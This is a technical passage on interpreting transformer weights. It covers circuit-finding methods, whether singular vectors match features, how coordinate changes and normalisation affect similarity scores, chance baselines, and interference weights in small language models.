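The 2024 method splits the attention score before the softmax, so it can treat a signal as important even if it raises every position's score equally, which has no effect on attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a method called ACC++. A candidate signal in ACC++ is the output of one earlier component (a head, an MLP or the token embedding) along one singular direction of the later head. The method estimates how much each candidate affects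 the actual attention weight. It then removes candidates in order of importance, recalculating the weight each time, until the head no longer attends to the token.

The resulting circuits are much smaller. On IOI sentences, ACC++ found an average of 154 connections in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 for a 2025 version of the method. In Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals use one singular direction.

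With one signal per connection, Franco and colleagues could also ask a language model to describe what each signal responds to. A description passed if it fitted the texts where the signal was strongest significantly better than it fitted random texts. In GPT-2 small, 63% of descriptions passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This test is fairly easy to pass, so the remaining signals are either noise or something that a short description can't capture.

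ACC++ also found that when the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and name mover 9.9 uses this signal to find the name. When the correct name comes first, 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. The combined signals entering its query in the two cases have a negative cosine. This fits well with the experiment on 8.10.1, in which opposite ends of a line made 9.9 avoid different names. ACC++ can identify that an MLP wrote a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write it.

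Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, use training to select the directions that matter for a task. They keep the model's weights fixed and give each singular component of every head and MLP a multiplier between 0 and 1. Training pushes as many multipliers as possible towards zero while keeping the model's predictions on the task close to the original. They found several components with different roles inside single name movers, though some of the surviving directions were hard to interpret. Because the multipliers are trained on one task, a component switched off for IOI may still be important for other tasks, as 8.3.0 could be.

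*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) applies this approach to a large model, Llama-70B. It patches individual QK components to find those that matter when the model picks items of a given kind from a list. Most of them are in the middle layers, which also contain the heads that do the filtering.

### Why should singular vectors match features?

All of these methods assume that singular vectors are good candidates for the directions a model uses to represent features. The decomposition doesn't guarantee this, because it always returns perpendicular directions, while features in superposition overlap.

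Suppose a head detects two features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), and reports them along two perpendicular write directions with equal strength. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives the following read directions:

| Singular read direction | Strength | Cosine with first feature | Cosine with second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.87, 0.5) | 1.22 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
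| (0.5, −0.87) | 0.71 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The first component responds to the sum of the features and the second to their difference. Neither corresponds to a single feature, and deleting either would damage the detection of both features. A component can therefore have a large causal effect in an experiment without being one of the model's own units.

Perpendicular features can also be hard to recover. If the head handles two of them with equal strength, every rotation of the two directions within their plane gives an equally valid decomposition, so the software returns an arbitrary one. If the strengths are almost equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the singular vectors by a large angle.

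Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, offer a reason why trained heads might avoid these problems. They trained a small model with known features. The model had to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and reconstruct them, and its attention head had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors lay along those two features.

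They also prove a version of this result. With fixed features and one pair to detect, the trained QK matrix has rank one. Its singular vectors are the two feature directions after a correction for their overlap with other features. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, the singular vectors match the feature directions exactly.

The reconstruction task penalises overlap, and when the head had several pairs to detect, the features it uses became nearly perpendicular to one another and to the rest during training. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors. This would answer the objection from superposition, because the features that matter to a given head would no longer overlap, even though the model as a whole has more features than dimensions.

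There are reasons to be careful about applying this to language models. The main experiments with several pairs gave each pair a different target strength, which avoids the problem of ties. Only one head read the features in these experiments, whereas 144 heads read those in GPT-2 small. Real features also aren't evenly spread. When Franco and colleagues froze the features in arrangements about as uneven as those they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. That is a close match for 10 dimensions, but at 0.75 almost half of a vector's squared length lies in other directions.

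The true features of a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present, then a few components should produce most of the attention score. The researchers found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. In Pythia's IOI heads, it developed during training, until one to four components were typically enough. The pattern disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values can't explain it. The largest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest singular values.

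So singular vectors are clearly better than random directions, but the test can't show that each one is a feature. As Franco and colleagues acknowledge, a direction shared by a large fraction of all features could also produce a few large contributions. The theory also covers only QK matrices. It gives some reason to expect that the query directions of 9.9 are meaningful, but 8.6.2 and 8.3.0 are components of OV matrices, and the evidence that they are meaningful comes from experiments such as the switching of names.

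The answer can also depend on which matrix one decomposes. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) cuts the output matrices of Gemma-2-2B into blocks of input columns and decomposes each block separately. It then measures how much of the model's output on Wikipedia text lies along the resulting directions. For the attention output in layer 18, an average direction from the blocks captured about 38% of the squared length beyond what a random direction would, compared with 10% for directions from the whole matrix. The whole matrix combines all the heads in a layer, so this isn't evidence against decomposing heads one by one. A larger share of the output also doesn't make a direction more meaningful, as the strongest components of the S-inhibition heads illustrate. But two reasonable ways of cutting up the same weights gave different directions, and one can't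 tell from the weights alone which to prefer. One alternative is to learn the components from the model's behaviour, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does.

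## How coordinates, normalisation and chance affect the scores

Manvi and Tajreen got different directions from the same weights because they split the weights up differently. A more basic version of this problem is that you can change the numbers in a model's weights without changing the model's output on any text. If this changes a score, part of that score reflects how the weights happen to be written rather than what the model computes.

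### Rewriting a head or a neuron

A head uses W_O and W_V only through their product, the OV matrix. Replacing W_O with W_O M and W_V with M⁻¹W_V, where M is any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, therefore doesn't change what the head does. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses rotations as M to find weights that are easier to round.

Suppose a small head has a W_O with the columns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). If we add the first column to the second and subtract the second row of W_V from the first, the OV matrix stays the same. But the second column becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), and its cosine with the read vector (0, 1, 0, 0) drops from 1 to 0.71. Comparing single columns of W_O with other vectors is therefore not meaningful. The composition score and the singular components do not change, because they depend only on the merged matrices.

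The Projection Kernel, proposed by Yamagiwa and colleagues, is also unaffected, because it uses only the span of a head's weights, the 64-dimensional subspace in which the head writes or reads, and the two columns above still span the same plane. Comparing two subspaces starts with the pair of directions, one from each subspace, that have the smallest angle between them, then takes the next such pair at right angles to the first, and so on for 64 pairs. The score is the sum of the squared cosines of these angles. It is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it does not depend on the strengths of the directions.

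Singh and colleagues used a variant that multiplies W_O directly by W_K, and its score can change even when the head's computation doesn't. If W_O has the columns above and the rows of W_K are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), the score is 0.5. Multiplying the first column of W_O by 10 and dividing the first row of W_V by 10 leaves the head's output unchanged but raises the score to 0.70.

We can rescale a ReLU neuron's weights without changing what it adds to the residual stream. Doubling its read vector and bias doubles its activation, and halving its write vector cancels this out. The write vector's dot products with later read vectors halve, but its cosines with them stay the same, so a ranking of ReLU neurons by dot product is partly arbitrary. The dot product of a neuron's write vector with its own read vector doesn't change, so we can still use it to tell whether the neuron halves a feature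 or erases it.

Multiplying a GPT-2 neuron's read vector by a number and dividing its write vector by the same number changes the neuron's output, because GeLU(1) is 0.84 but GeLU(2) is 1.95, which is more than double. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes how gated neurons like those in Llama allow this rescaling for the linear read vector, as long as the gate stays fixed. Training usually penalises large weights, which favours read and write vectors of similar length, so the lengths in a trained model are less arbitrary than they could be.

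### Stretching the residual stream

We can also change the coordinates of the stream itself. If we make its second entry ten times as large, the second entry of every write vector must grow tenfold and that of every read vector must shrink tenfold. In general, for any invertible matrix A, each write vector w becomes Aw and each read vector r becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀr, and A cancels in every dot product between a read vector and a write vector.

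| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Write vector w | (0, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 20, 0, 1) |
| Read vector r | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0.1, 0, 1) |
| Dot product r · w | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine of r and w | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Cosine of w with another write vector, initially (0, 1, 0, −2) | 0 | 0.97 |

In a model without normalisation, both versions describe the same network equally well. Two neurons write in perpendicular directions in one version and almost parallel directions in the other, so whether those directions are similar has no definite answer. The most serious objection to cosine similarity itself is that it requires a way of measuring length, and nothing in such a model favours one way over another.

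Yamagiwa and colleagues raise a form of this objection against the composition score, which also changes when A and A⁻¹ are inserted between two heads. They are right, but the Projection Kernel changes too. For two one-dimensional subspaces, it equals the squared cosine of the angle between them, which drops from 0.60 to 0.01 in the example. Virtual weights do not change, and neither do tables that go all the way from tokens to tokens, like those behind the eigenvalue test for induction heads.

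### Why normalisation makes angles meaningful

Real transformers normalise the stream before each component reads it, so changing the weights can't compensate for most stretches. RMSNorm divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. The stretch above doesn't change the length of (1, 0, 2, 0) but makes (0, 3, 0, 0) ten times as long. To keep the model's output the same, the weights would have to compensate by a different factor on each text, which fixed weights can't do.

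Rotations preserve every length, so they remain possible. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream wouldn't change what the model does. They say the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual entries aren't special. *ARO* (2026) sets out the exact version for RMSNorm, which requires rotating the reading and writing matrices of all layers together. GPT-2's layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, but *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to move this step and the learned multipliers into the neighbouring weights, leaving a plain RMSNorm.

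Rotating the stream requires moving the multipliers, called gains, out of the normalisation layer. Each gain multiplies one entry of the stream, so a rotation that mixes entries would otherwise apply the wrong multipliers. If the gains stay in the layer, one can only reorder the entries or flip their signs. These changes are the signed permutations in the title of *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026).

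The last two columns of the table assume that the gains are in the read weights.

| Measure | Rewritten head | Rescaled ReLU neuron | Stretched stream | Rotated stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of a write and a later read vector | does not apply | changes | same | same |
| Cosine of a write and a later read vector | does not apply | same | changes | same |
| Cosine of two write vectors | does not apply | same | changes | same |
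| Cosine of one column of W_O and a read vector | changes | does not apply | changes | same |
| Composition score | same | does not apply | changes | same |
| Projection Kernel | same | does not apply | changes | same |

Cosines are therefore not arbitrary in a model with normalisation, because the only coordinate changes that leave its computation unchanged are rotations, which preserve angles. The cosine may still not be the best measure, because normalisation depends on the length of the whole stream, while the signal a component reads depends on which directions the stream uses.

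### Folding the gains into the weights

Folding the gains into the read weights never changes the output, but it changes most scores. Suppose the gains before our later neuron are 1, 0.2, 1 and 2. Its read vector (1, 1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0.2, 0, 2). The dot product with w = (0, 2, 0, 1) falls from 3 to 2.4, and the cosine falls from 0.77 to 0.48. Only the folded values describe the model, because the gains are always applied before the neuron reads the stream.

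Layer normalisation also removes whatever a component adds equally to all entries. We account for this by subtracting the mean from each write vector and each folded read vector. With equal gains, centring our original pair reduces the dot product from 3 to 0.75 and the cosine from 0.77 to 0.52. The effect is so large because all the nonzero entries of these short vectors are positive. In 768 dimensions, it is large only for vectors with an unusually large mean.

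TransformerLens, a software library that many interpretability researchers use, applies both steps by default when it loads a model. Two people can therefore compute "the" composition scores of GPT-2 small and get different answers. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how different. They took the 20 highest-scoring connections into queries, keys and values, 60 in all, and checked how many stayed at the top after preprocessing:

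| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 19 | 20 | 18 | 57 |
| Composition score | 1 | 4 | 11 | 18 |

The second row adds up to 16, so one of its numbers must be wrong, but most of the top connections changed whichever total is right. The composition score depends heavily on a head's strongest directions, which the gains and centring probably alter. After preprocessing, many of the same pairs ranked at the top for both queries and keys, so the score may distinguish less well between the two.

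The result shows that the Projection Kernel is robust, as Yamagiwa and colleagues say, which is useful to anyone who doesn't know how somebody else prepared their weights. But a stable score isn't necessarily accurate, and the changes in the composition score could be corrections. Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared the two measures on the IOI heads, but they used the original weights. A composition score computed from those weights doesn't describe the model's actual connections, so a comparison on folded weights would be fairer.

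They also observed that QK matrices in GPT-2 small get smaller with depth and OV matrices get larger, and suspect that this makes composition scores hard to compare. Size alone can't be the reason, since the score divides it out. The shape of the spectrum might also change with depth, which would affect the score.

### Streams that use some directions more than others

The composition score treats all input directions as equally common. In the earlier example, a matrix that triples the first of two coordinates and leaves the second alone had an average squared gain of 5. Now suppose that real inputs hardly vary along the first coordinate, with a mean square of 0.01 there and 1.99 along the second. The average squared gain is then (9 × 0.01 + 1.99)/2 = 1.04, so the tripling hardly matters on real text.

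Trained models use their space unevenly. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models, token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. A few dominant dimensions can also make unrelated vectors align. Suppose vectors have 768 entries, and the same entry is 10 in every vector while the others are about 1 in size with random signs. The squared length is 767 + 100 = 867, so two such vectors have an average cosine of 100/867, or 0.12. This is about three times the typical size of a chance cosine, but it isn't evidence that any particular pair is related. Subtracting the average vector before computing cosines can correct for this, but it also removes a real message if many components send it in the same direction.

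Length causes a similar problem in vocabulary projection. In GPT-2 small, tokens with long unembedding vectors tend to be rare, and the model's final normalisation adds a constant that lowers their logits on every text. When Yamagiwa and colleagues projected the unembedding vectors onto head subspaces, the size of a token's projection correlated at 0.73 with the length of its vector. A list of a head's top tokens would therefore favour rare tokens. Dividing by length changed the correlation to −0.39, which shifts the bias towards tokens that the model actually produces.

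### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, but Llama and many other newer models encode position inside the attention heads. Rotary position encoding splits each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens.

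Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. If a query and a key match perfectly in one pair, the match contributes cos(speed × distance) to the attention score. At a speed of 1 radian per token and a distance of 3 tokens, it contributes cos 3 = −0.99, so a perfect match lowers the score. At 0.001 radians per token, it contributes 0.995 even at a distance of 100 tokens.

A head with rotary position encoding has a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens, and the product W_QᵀW_K is correct only at distance zero. Q- and K-composition scores computed from this product can therefore be wrong for tokens that are further apart. V-composition scores are unaffected because the encoding doesn't change the values.

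How much this matters differs between heads. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures how far a head's QK matrix moves away from the ordinary product. The measure is the squared norm of the difference divided by the squared norm of the ordinary product, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It had a rank correlation of −0.55 to −0.74 with induction behaviour in four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads match content over any distance, so it makes sense that their QK matrices vary little with distance. The ordinary product is probably a fair approximation for these heads.

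Bento calls a low value necessary for induction. That seems too strong, because finding the ten strongest induction heads in Mistral-7B requires including the 30% of heads with the lowest values. Bento also acknowledges that adding the same number to all of a query's attention scores can change the measure, even though it doesn't change the softmax output.

Rotary encoding also removes most of the freedom to rewrite queries and keys. In GPT-2 one can transform them with any invertible matrix, but with rotary encoding one can only rotate and rescale within each pair of entries. Each pair of rows in W_Q and W_K therefore has a fixed meaning, because it corresponds to a particular rotation speed. Rotary encoding doesn't change the freedom to rewrite W_O and W_V.

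### What chance alone produces

Even a score that doesn't depend on coordinates has to be compared with what unrelated weights would give. The cosine between a random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions and the first coordinate axis is the vector's first entry. The squares of all 768 entries add up to 1 and every entry has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/768. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The choice of axis doesn't matter, so this holds for any two random directions.

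The squared composition score is a weighted average of squared cosines, so its chance average is also 1/768, whatever the spectra of the two heads, and the score itself is typically near 0.036. The Projection Kernel equals the sum of the squared cosines between 64 perpendicular directions in one subspace and 64 in the other, so its chance average is 64 × 64/768 = 5.33.

The spread is harder to derive, because perpendicular directions aren't independent. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a variance of 2m²(d − m)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2)) for m-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional stream. For GPT-2 small, this gives a standard deviation of 0.11. The formula agreed well with 100,000 simulated pairs.

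A Projection Kernel of 6 is six standard deviations above chance, but only 0.67 above the chance level on a scale that goes up to 64. Random scores vary so little that almost any pair of trained heads will differ significantly from chance, which makes significance a poor measure of how much the heads overlap.

The spread of chance composition scores depends on the spectra, although their average does not. For two heads with 64 equal strengths, chance scores vary by about 0.0004 around 0.036. For two heads with a single direction each, the score is the absolute value of one cosine and can easily be 0.01 or 0.07. A score of 0.041 would therefore be more than ten standard deviations above chance for the first pair, but within the ordinary range of chance for the second.

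### Searching 620 million pairs

The more pairs one compares, the larger the best accidental match. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of an earlier and a later neuron. If all their weights pointed in random directions, we would expect these numbers of high cosines:

| Cosine above | Share of random pairs | Expected number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28% | 1.7 million |
| 0.15 | 0.0015% | 9,000 |
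| 0.2 | 0.000001% | 7 |

By chance alone, the largest cosine between any two neurons in the model would be about 0.21. A cosine of 0.2 is 5.5 standard deviations from zero, which is strong evidence of alignment if we chose the two neurons beforehand, but no evidence if we found them by searching the whole model. To limit the chance of any false positive in that search to 5%, we would need a cutoff of about 0.23.

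Wang's cutoff of 0.5 for aligned neurons is far above this chance level. Kearney plotted each write vector's best match among the 4,096 neurons of a layer in GPT-2 Medium, whose stream has 1,024 dimensions. The best of 4,096 random matches would have a cosine of about 0.11, so random matching doesn't explain the matches above Kearney's cutoff of 0.4 either.

These calculations assume that the weights spread evenly over all dimensions. If the neurons of GPT-2 small used only 100 of the 768 dimensions, chance cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a maximum of about 0.55. Around 30 pairs would then pass even the cutoff of 0.5. A high cosine is therefore less surprising when the weights effectively use fewer dimensions.

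The number of comparisons can also be misleading. Some newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value weights. An earlier head then has exactly the same Projection Kernel score with the keys of every head in a group, so its high scores with that group amount to one finding.

### Choosing a baseline

Trained weights aren't evenly spread across directions, so comparing a score with random directions shows only whether two components are more similar than chance would make them if the weights were evenly spread. Other baselines keep more of the trained model's structure, so a score that exceeds them shows something more specific about the two components.

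| Baseline | What it keeps | What a higher score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random matrices of the same shape | the dimensions | the weights line up more than random ones |
| A trained head, rotated at random | the head's strengths | the same, but with the right spread for these strengths |
| Neurons with shuffled weights | the typical size of each entry | a few large entries aren't the whole explanation |
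| The same model before training | the architecture and initial weights | training produced the alignment |
| Other trained pairs of the same kind | most general effects of training | this pair is unusual |
| Pairs in reverse order | training and widely shared directions | alignment favours pairs that can communicate |

Elhage and colleagues used the first of these baselines when they subtracted the average score of random matrices. This works for the average composition score, which is the same for all spectra. But a matrix of random numbers has fairly similar strengths in all directions, so its scores vary less than those of heads with a few strong directions. A significance test that used this smaller spread would produce too many false positives. Rotating the actual heads avoids this problem.

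One can shuffle neuron weights by randomly redistributing the first entries of all write vectors among the neurons, then the second entries, and so on. An entry that is large in every neuron stays large, so this baseline accounts for dominant entries. However, it depends on the coordinates. Rotating the whole model first would spread a dominant direction over many entries, and the same shuffle would largely destroy it.

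An untrained model is of limited use as a control because its weights are random, so it gives almost the same result as random matrices, as the Pythia models did at the start of Wang's measurements. A higher score after training shows that training caused the alignment, but not that the alignment is specific to useful connections. A model trained on scrambled text would be a better control, because it would share many side effects of training without having learned much about language.

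Comparing a pair of heads with other trained pairs removes the effect of directions that all heads share. Wang did this by keeping only connections that were exceptional for their composition type and distance in layers. But if most pairs do communicate, none of them will stand out.

Pairs in reverse order are perhaps the most informative control, because an earlier head can't read what a later head writes, but both have gone through the same training. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the distribution of Projection Kernels in GPT-2 small with the random distribution for every combination of weights. The two distributions were very different for earlier outputs and later queries, keys or values. They were closest for earlier values and later outputs, where no communication is possible. This is good evidence that the overlap between writers and later readers isn't just a general effect of training.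 However, even the closest distribution had a noticeably different spread from the random one, and Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using the random distribution for significance tests between types of weights.

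## Large connections that do nothing useful

A connection can stand out against all of these baselines and still hurt the model's performance. Training can't set every virtual weight separately, because a model has far more virtual weights than stored weights, and they all pass through the same narrow stream. Strengthening one useful connection therefore changes others too, sometimes by a large amount.

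### Five features in two dimensions

Imagine a model that keeps track of five subjects, with one writer and one reader for each. Every writer should have a virtual weight of 1 to its own reader and 0 to the other four, which takes five dimensions. If the stream has only two, one of the best available arrangements spaces the five directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and gives each reader the same direction as its writer. The virtual weights are then:

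| Reader | French writer | Code writer | Music writer | Law writer | Cooking writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Code | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Music | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Law | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Cooking | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

Only the five entries on the diagonal are intended. As in the earlier example with three features, a ReLU can hide the effect of the other 20 as long as one subject comes up at a time. If every reader has a bias of −0.31, the right reader outputs 0.69 and the others output zero. But when French and music come up together, both of their readers fall to −0.12 before the ReLU and output zero, while the reader for code, which lies between them, outputs 0.31. This does little harm if texts about French music are rare. The loss should therefore be lower when the largest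 accidental weights are between features that never occur together.

Accidental weights are unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. With n features in d dimensions, the table of virtual weights has rank at most d. Its diagonal holds the n intended weights, each equal to 1, so its squared entries must add up to at least n²/d. Subtracting the n contributed by the diagonal leaves an average squared accidental weight of at least (n − d) / (d(n − 1)), even if the write and read vectors differ. For five features in two dimensions this is 0.375, or a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.61, which the circle achieves. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions the typical size is at least 0.061, and random directions already give 0.0625. Training can therefore hardly reduce the total interference in such a model, but it can change which pairs get most of it.

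A similar effect occurs when a stored matrix connects two sets of overlapping features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) calls this weight superposition. A matrix with an intended connection of strength 2 also connects any other source and target that overlap with the intended ones. If the two sources have a dot product of 0.6 and the two targets have a dot product of 0.5, the unrelated pair gets a virtual weight of 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.

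*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) explains that overlap between features can strengthen the signal when the features tend to occur together. For example, if most texts about Paris also concern France, a positive virtual weight from the writer for Paris to the reader for France helps the reader detect France. Deciding whether a connection between two different features is interference therefore requires knowing what the connection does on real text.

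### Toy models with a known answer

In a language model, nobody knows beforehand which connections are intended. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small networks whose intended connections they knew. The first network compresses 100 features, each active 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and must then reconstruct them with a ReLU. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself.

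Interference can be defined in two ways. The first definition is the difference between an observed virtual weight and its ideal value. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. These definitions can give different results. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, the interference is −0.2 under the first definition, but under the second the whole weight is real because removing it would increase the loss.

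The first definition also assumes that one can divide a weight into an intended part and a remainder. Olah and colleagues doubt this is always possible. In their example, a network has to double two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, so adding up a separate weight for each would give the wrong answer.

When they trained a second network from a different random seed, the intended weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the accidental weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This supports the idea that the accidental weights are a by-product of packing. They had seen something similar in the one-layer language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues split into features in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

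A cutoff on size would work well in this first network. It would not have worked in the language model, where a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had intended and accidental connections of similar size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, to imitate a sparse random circuit. If its eight blocks of features are equally large, only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are intended. The network has many more weights than that (4,096), but everything has to pass through 16 dimensions. In this network, intended and accidental weights do overlap in size.

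Olah and colleagues had to search for settings with this behaviour, and it didn't last when they trained the network to convergence. The model is therefore an existence proof, and they ask readers to treat all the note's claims with low confidence. Another of their experiments agrees with the circle example. They trained a network on two sets of 100 features that never occur together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative.

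### Correcting for joint activity

Researchers at Anthropic ran into the same problem in 2025 in an 18-layer language model whose MLPs they had replaced with a transcoder. Each unit, or feature, in this transcoder can write to several later layers, so the virtual weight from one feature to another uses the sum of the first feature's write vectors in the layers between them.

One feature was active where the text was about to name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games. The researchers then examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active at the same time. Inferring an effect from a possible connection requires both features to be active together, so the inference fails for these pairs.

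They used two corrections, which multiply the virtual weight V by a measure of joint activity. Let a be the activation of the source and b that of the target:

- Expected residual attribution (ERA) is V times the average of a, counting a as zero wherever the target is inactive. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had already used this measure.
- Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is V times the average of ab, divided by the average of b. It gives more weight to places where the target is strongly active.

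Suppose a source is active at four of ten token positions, with an activation of 2 at each. Target A is active only at the other six. Target B has an activation of 1 at one of the source's four positions and 4 at each of the other six. Target C has an activation of 1 at only the source's four positions. Target D would also be active at those four, but the source switches it off.

| Target | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
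|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| D | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures correctly rate the large weight to A as unimportant. They also rate the weight to D as unimportant, although it matters a great deal. They miss it because a source that reliably switches off its target is never active together with it. TWERA ranks C first even though C has the smallest virtual weight, so the ranking depends more on which features are active together than on how strongly they connect.

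In practice, sorting by TWERA put many more game-related features at the top of the game feature's list, but some connections with a high TWERA had extremely small virtual weights, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure handles inhibition badly. In the toy model, Olah and colleagues compared virtual weights, measures of this kind and how often features were active together with each weight's effect on the loss. These easily computed scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they kept than by how many of the real weights they found. Judging them by total benefit is reasonable because losing one important connection is worse than losing many unimportant ones.

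### A language model with 331 million connections

Testing whether a connection makes a language model worse requires removing it and measuring the loss, because knowing that the two features it connects are never active together doesn't show that the connection does harm. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) ran this test in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their transformer has one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

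They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied the weights along every path between tokens, features and logits. The input side has 5,120 units because it includes the 1,024 positions as well as the tokens.

| Connections | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input → logits | 21.0 |
| Input → features | 21.0 |
| Features → logits | 16.8 |
| Input → logits, through the four OV matrices | 83.9 |
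| Input → features, through the four OV matrices | 83.9 |
| Input ↔ input, in the four QK matrices | 104.9 |

There are about 331 million virtual weights, computed from 2.9 million stored ones. They reproduce the original model exactly when combined with a correction for the transcoder's errors. This is possible because the model has no normalisation, so each virtual weight is the same for every text.

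Turner and colleagues then scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is roughly how much the model's output probabilities would change without it, whether for better or worse. For a virtual weight w that leads to the logit of a token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p (1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives to the token. (For an input token, s is 1 where the token occurs and 0 elsewhere.) For weights that lead to features or attention scores, they follow the effect through to the logits. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes it. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful.

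A token can have one weight of size 2 that leads to a word with a probability of 0.01%, and another of size 1 that leads to a word with a probability of 30%.

| | Weight of 2 to the impossible word | Weight of 1 to the likely word |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, where the source token occurs | 0.0002 | 0.105 |
| Change in loss without it, if the word comes next | +2.00 | +0.79 |
| Change in loss without it, if another word comes next | −0.00009 | −0.21 |

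The smaller weight is over 500 times as effective. If the likely word really comes next 30% of the time, removing its weight raises the loss by 0.09 on average, so the weight is helpful even though it increases the loss in the other 70% of cases. If the word came next only 10% of the time, the weight would be just as effective but harmful. The weight to the impossible word is also harmful if that word never comes next, but it increases the loss so little that training barely corrects it.

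A single weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so estimating its helpfulness takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness for all 331 million weights on 537 million tokens. They measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples of weights, using a billion tokens for the random samples.

### "IN" and "utions"

The word ACETYLCHOLINE, which occurs in a capitalised paper title in the training data, illustrates how hard such weights are to read. After "ACETYLCHOLIN" the next token should be "E". The direct path from the current token and its position raises "Mrs" most, the attention heads raise "ely" most, and the MLP raises "ATION" most. All three also raise "E" a fair amount, so its total score is high.

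When the current token is "IN", its largest virtual weight to any logit is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect the weight has is harmful. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because competing paths push the probability of "utions" close to zero wherever "IN" occurs.

Sorting by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible continuations in capitals. The size of a virtual weight from "IN" hardly indicates whether the connection is useful. A typical weight is about a third of the largest, but its effectiveness is about 1/10,000 of the maximum.

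This is the strongest evidence in the study. The connection runs directly from one token to another, so a badly chosen feature or an inaccurate transcoder can't explain it. The conclusion is also firmer than the one about component 8.3.0 in GPT-2 small, which had little effect on IOI sentences but could still be useful on other text, because Turner and colleagues checked "IN" and "utions" on all of the model's training data.

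### Three transcoder features

Large weights can also be useful, as they are for one feature that is active on Chinese text. Its largest virtual weights to the logits lead to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin many Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights lower the logits of pieces of European words. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list.

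A second feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest virtual weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script, and these connections are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down, but some harmful weights remain near the top among the helpful ones because effectiveness doesn't measure whether a change is for the better.

The third feature is active mainly on line breaks inside blocks of consecutive code declarations. Its largest positive virtual weights come from positions, so someone judging by the weights would think it detects particular positions in the text. The weight from the line break is one of many small ones.

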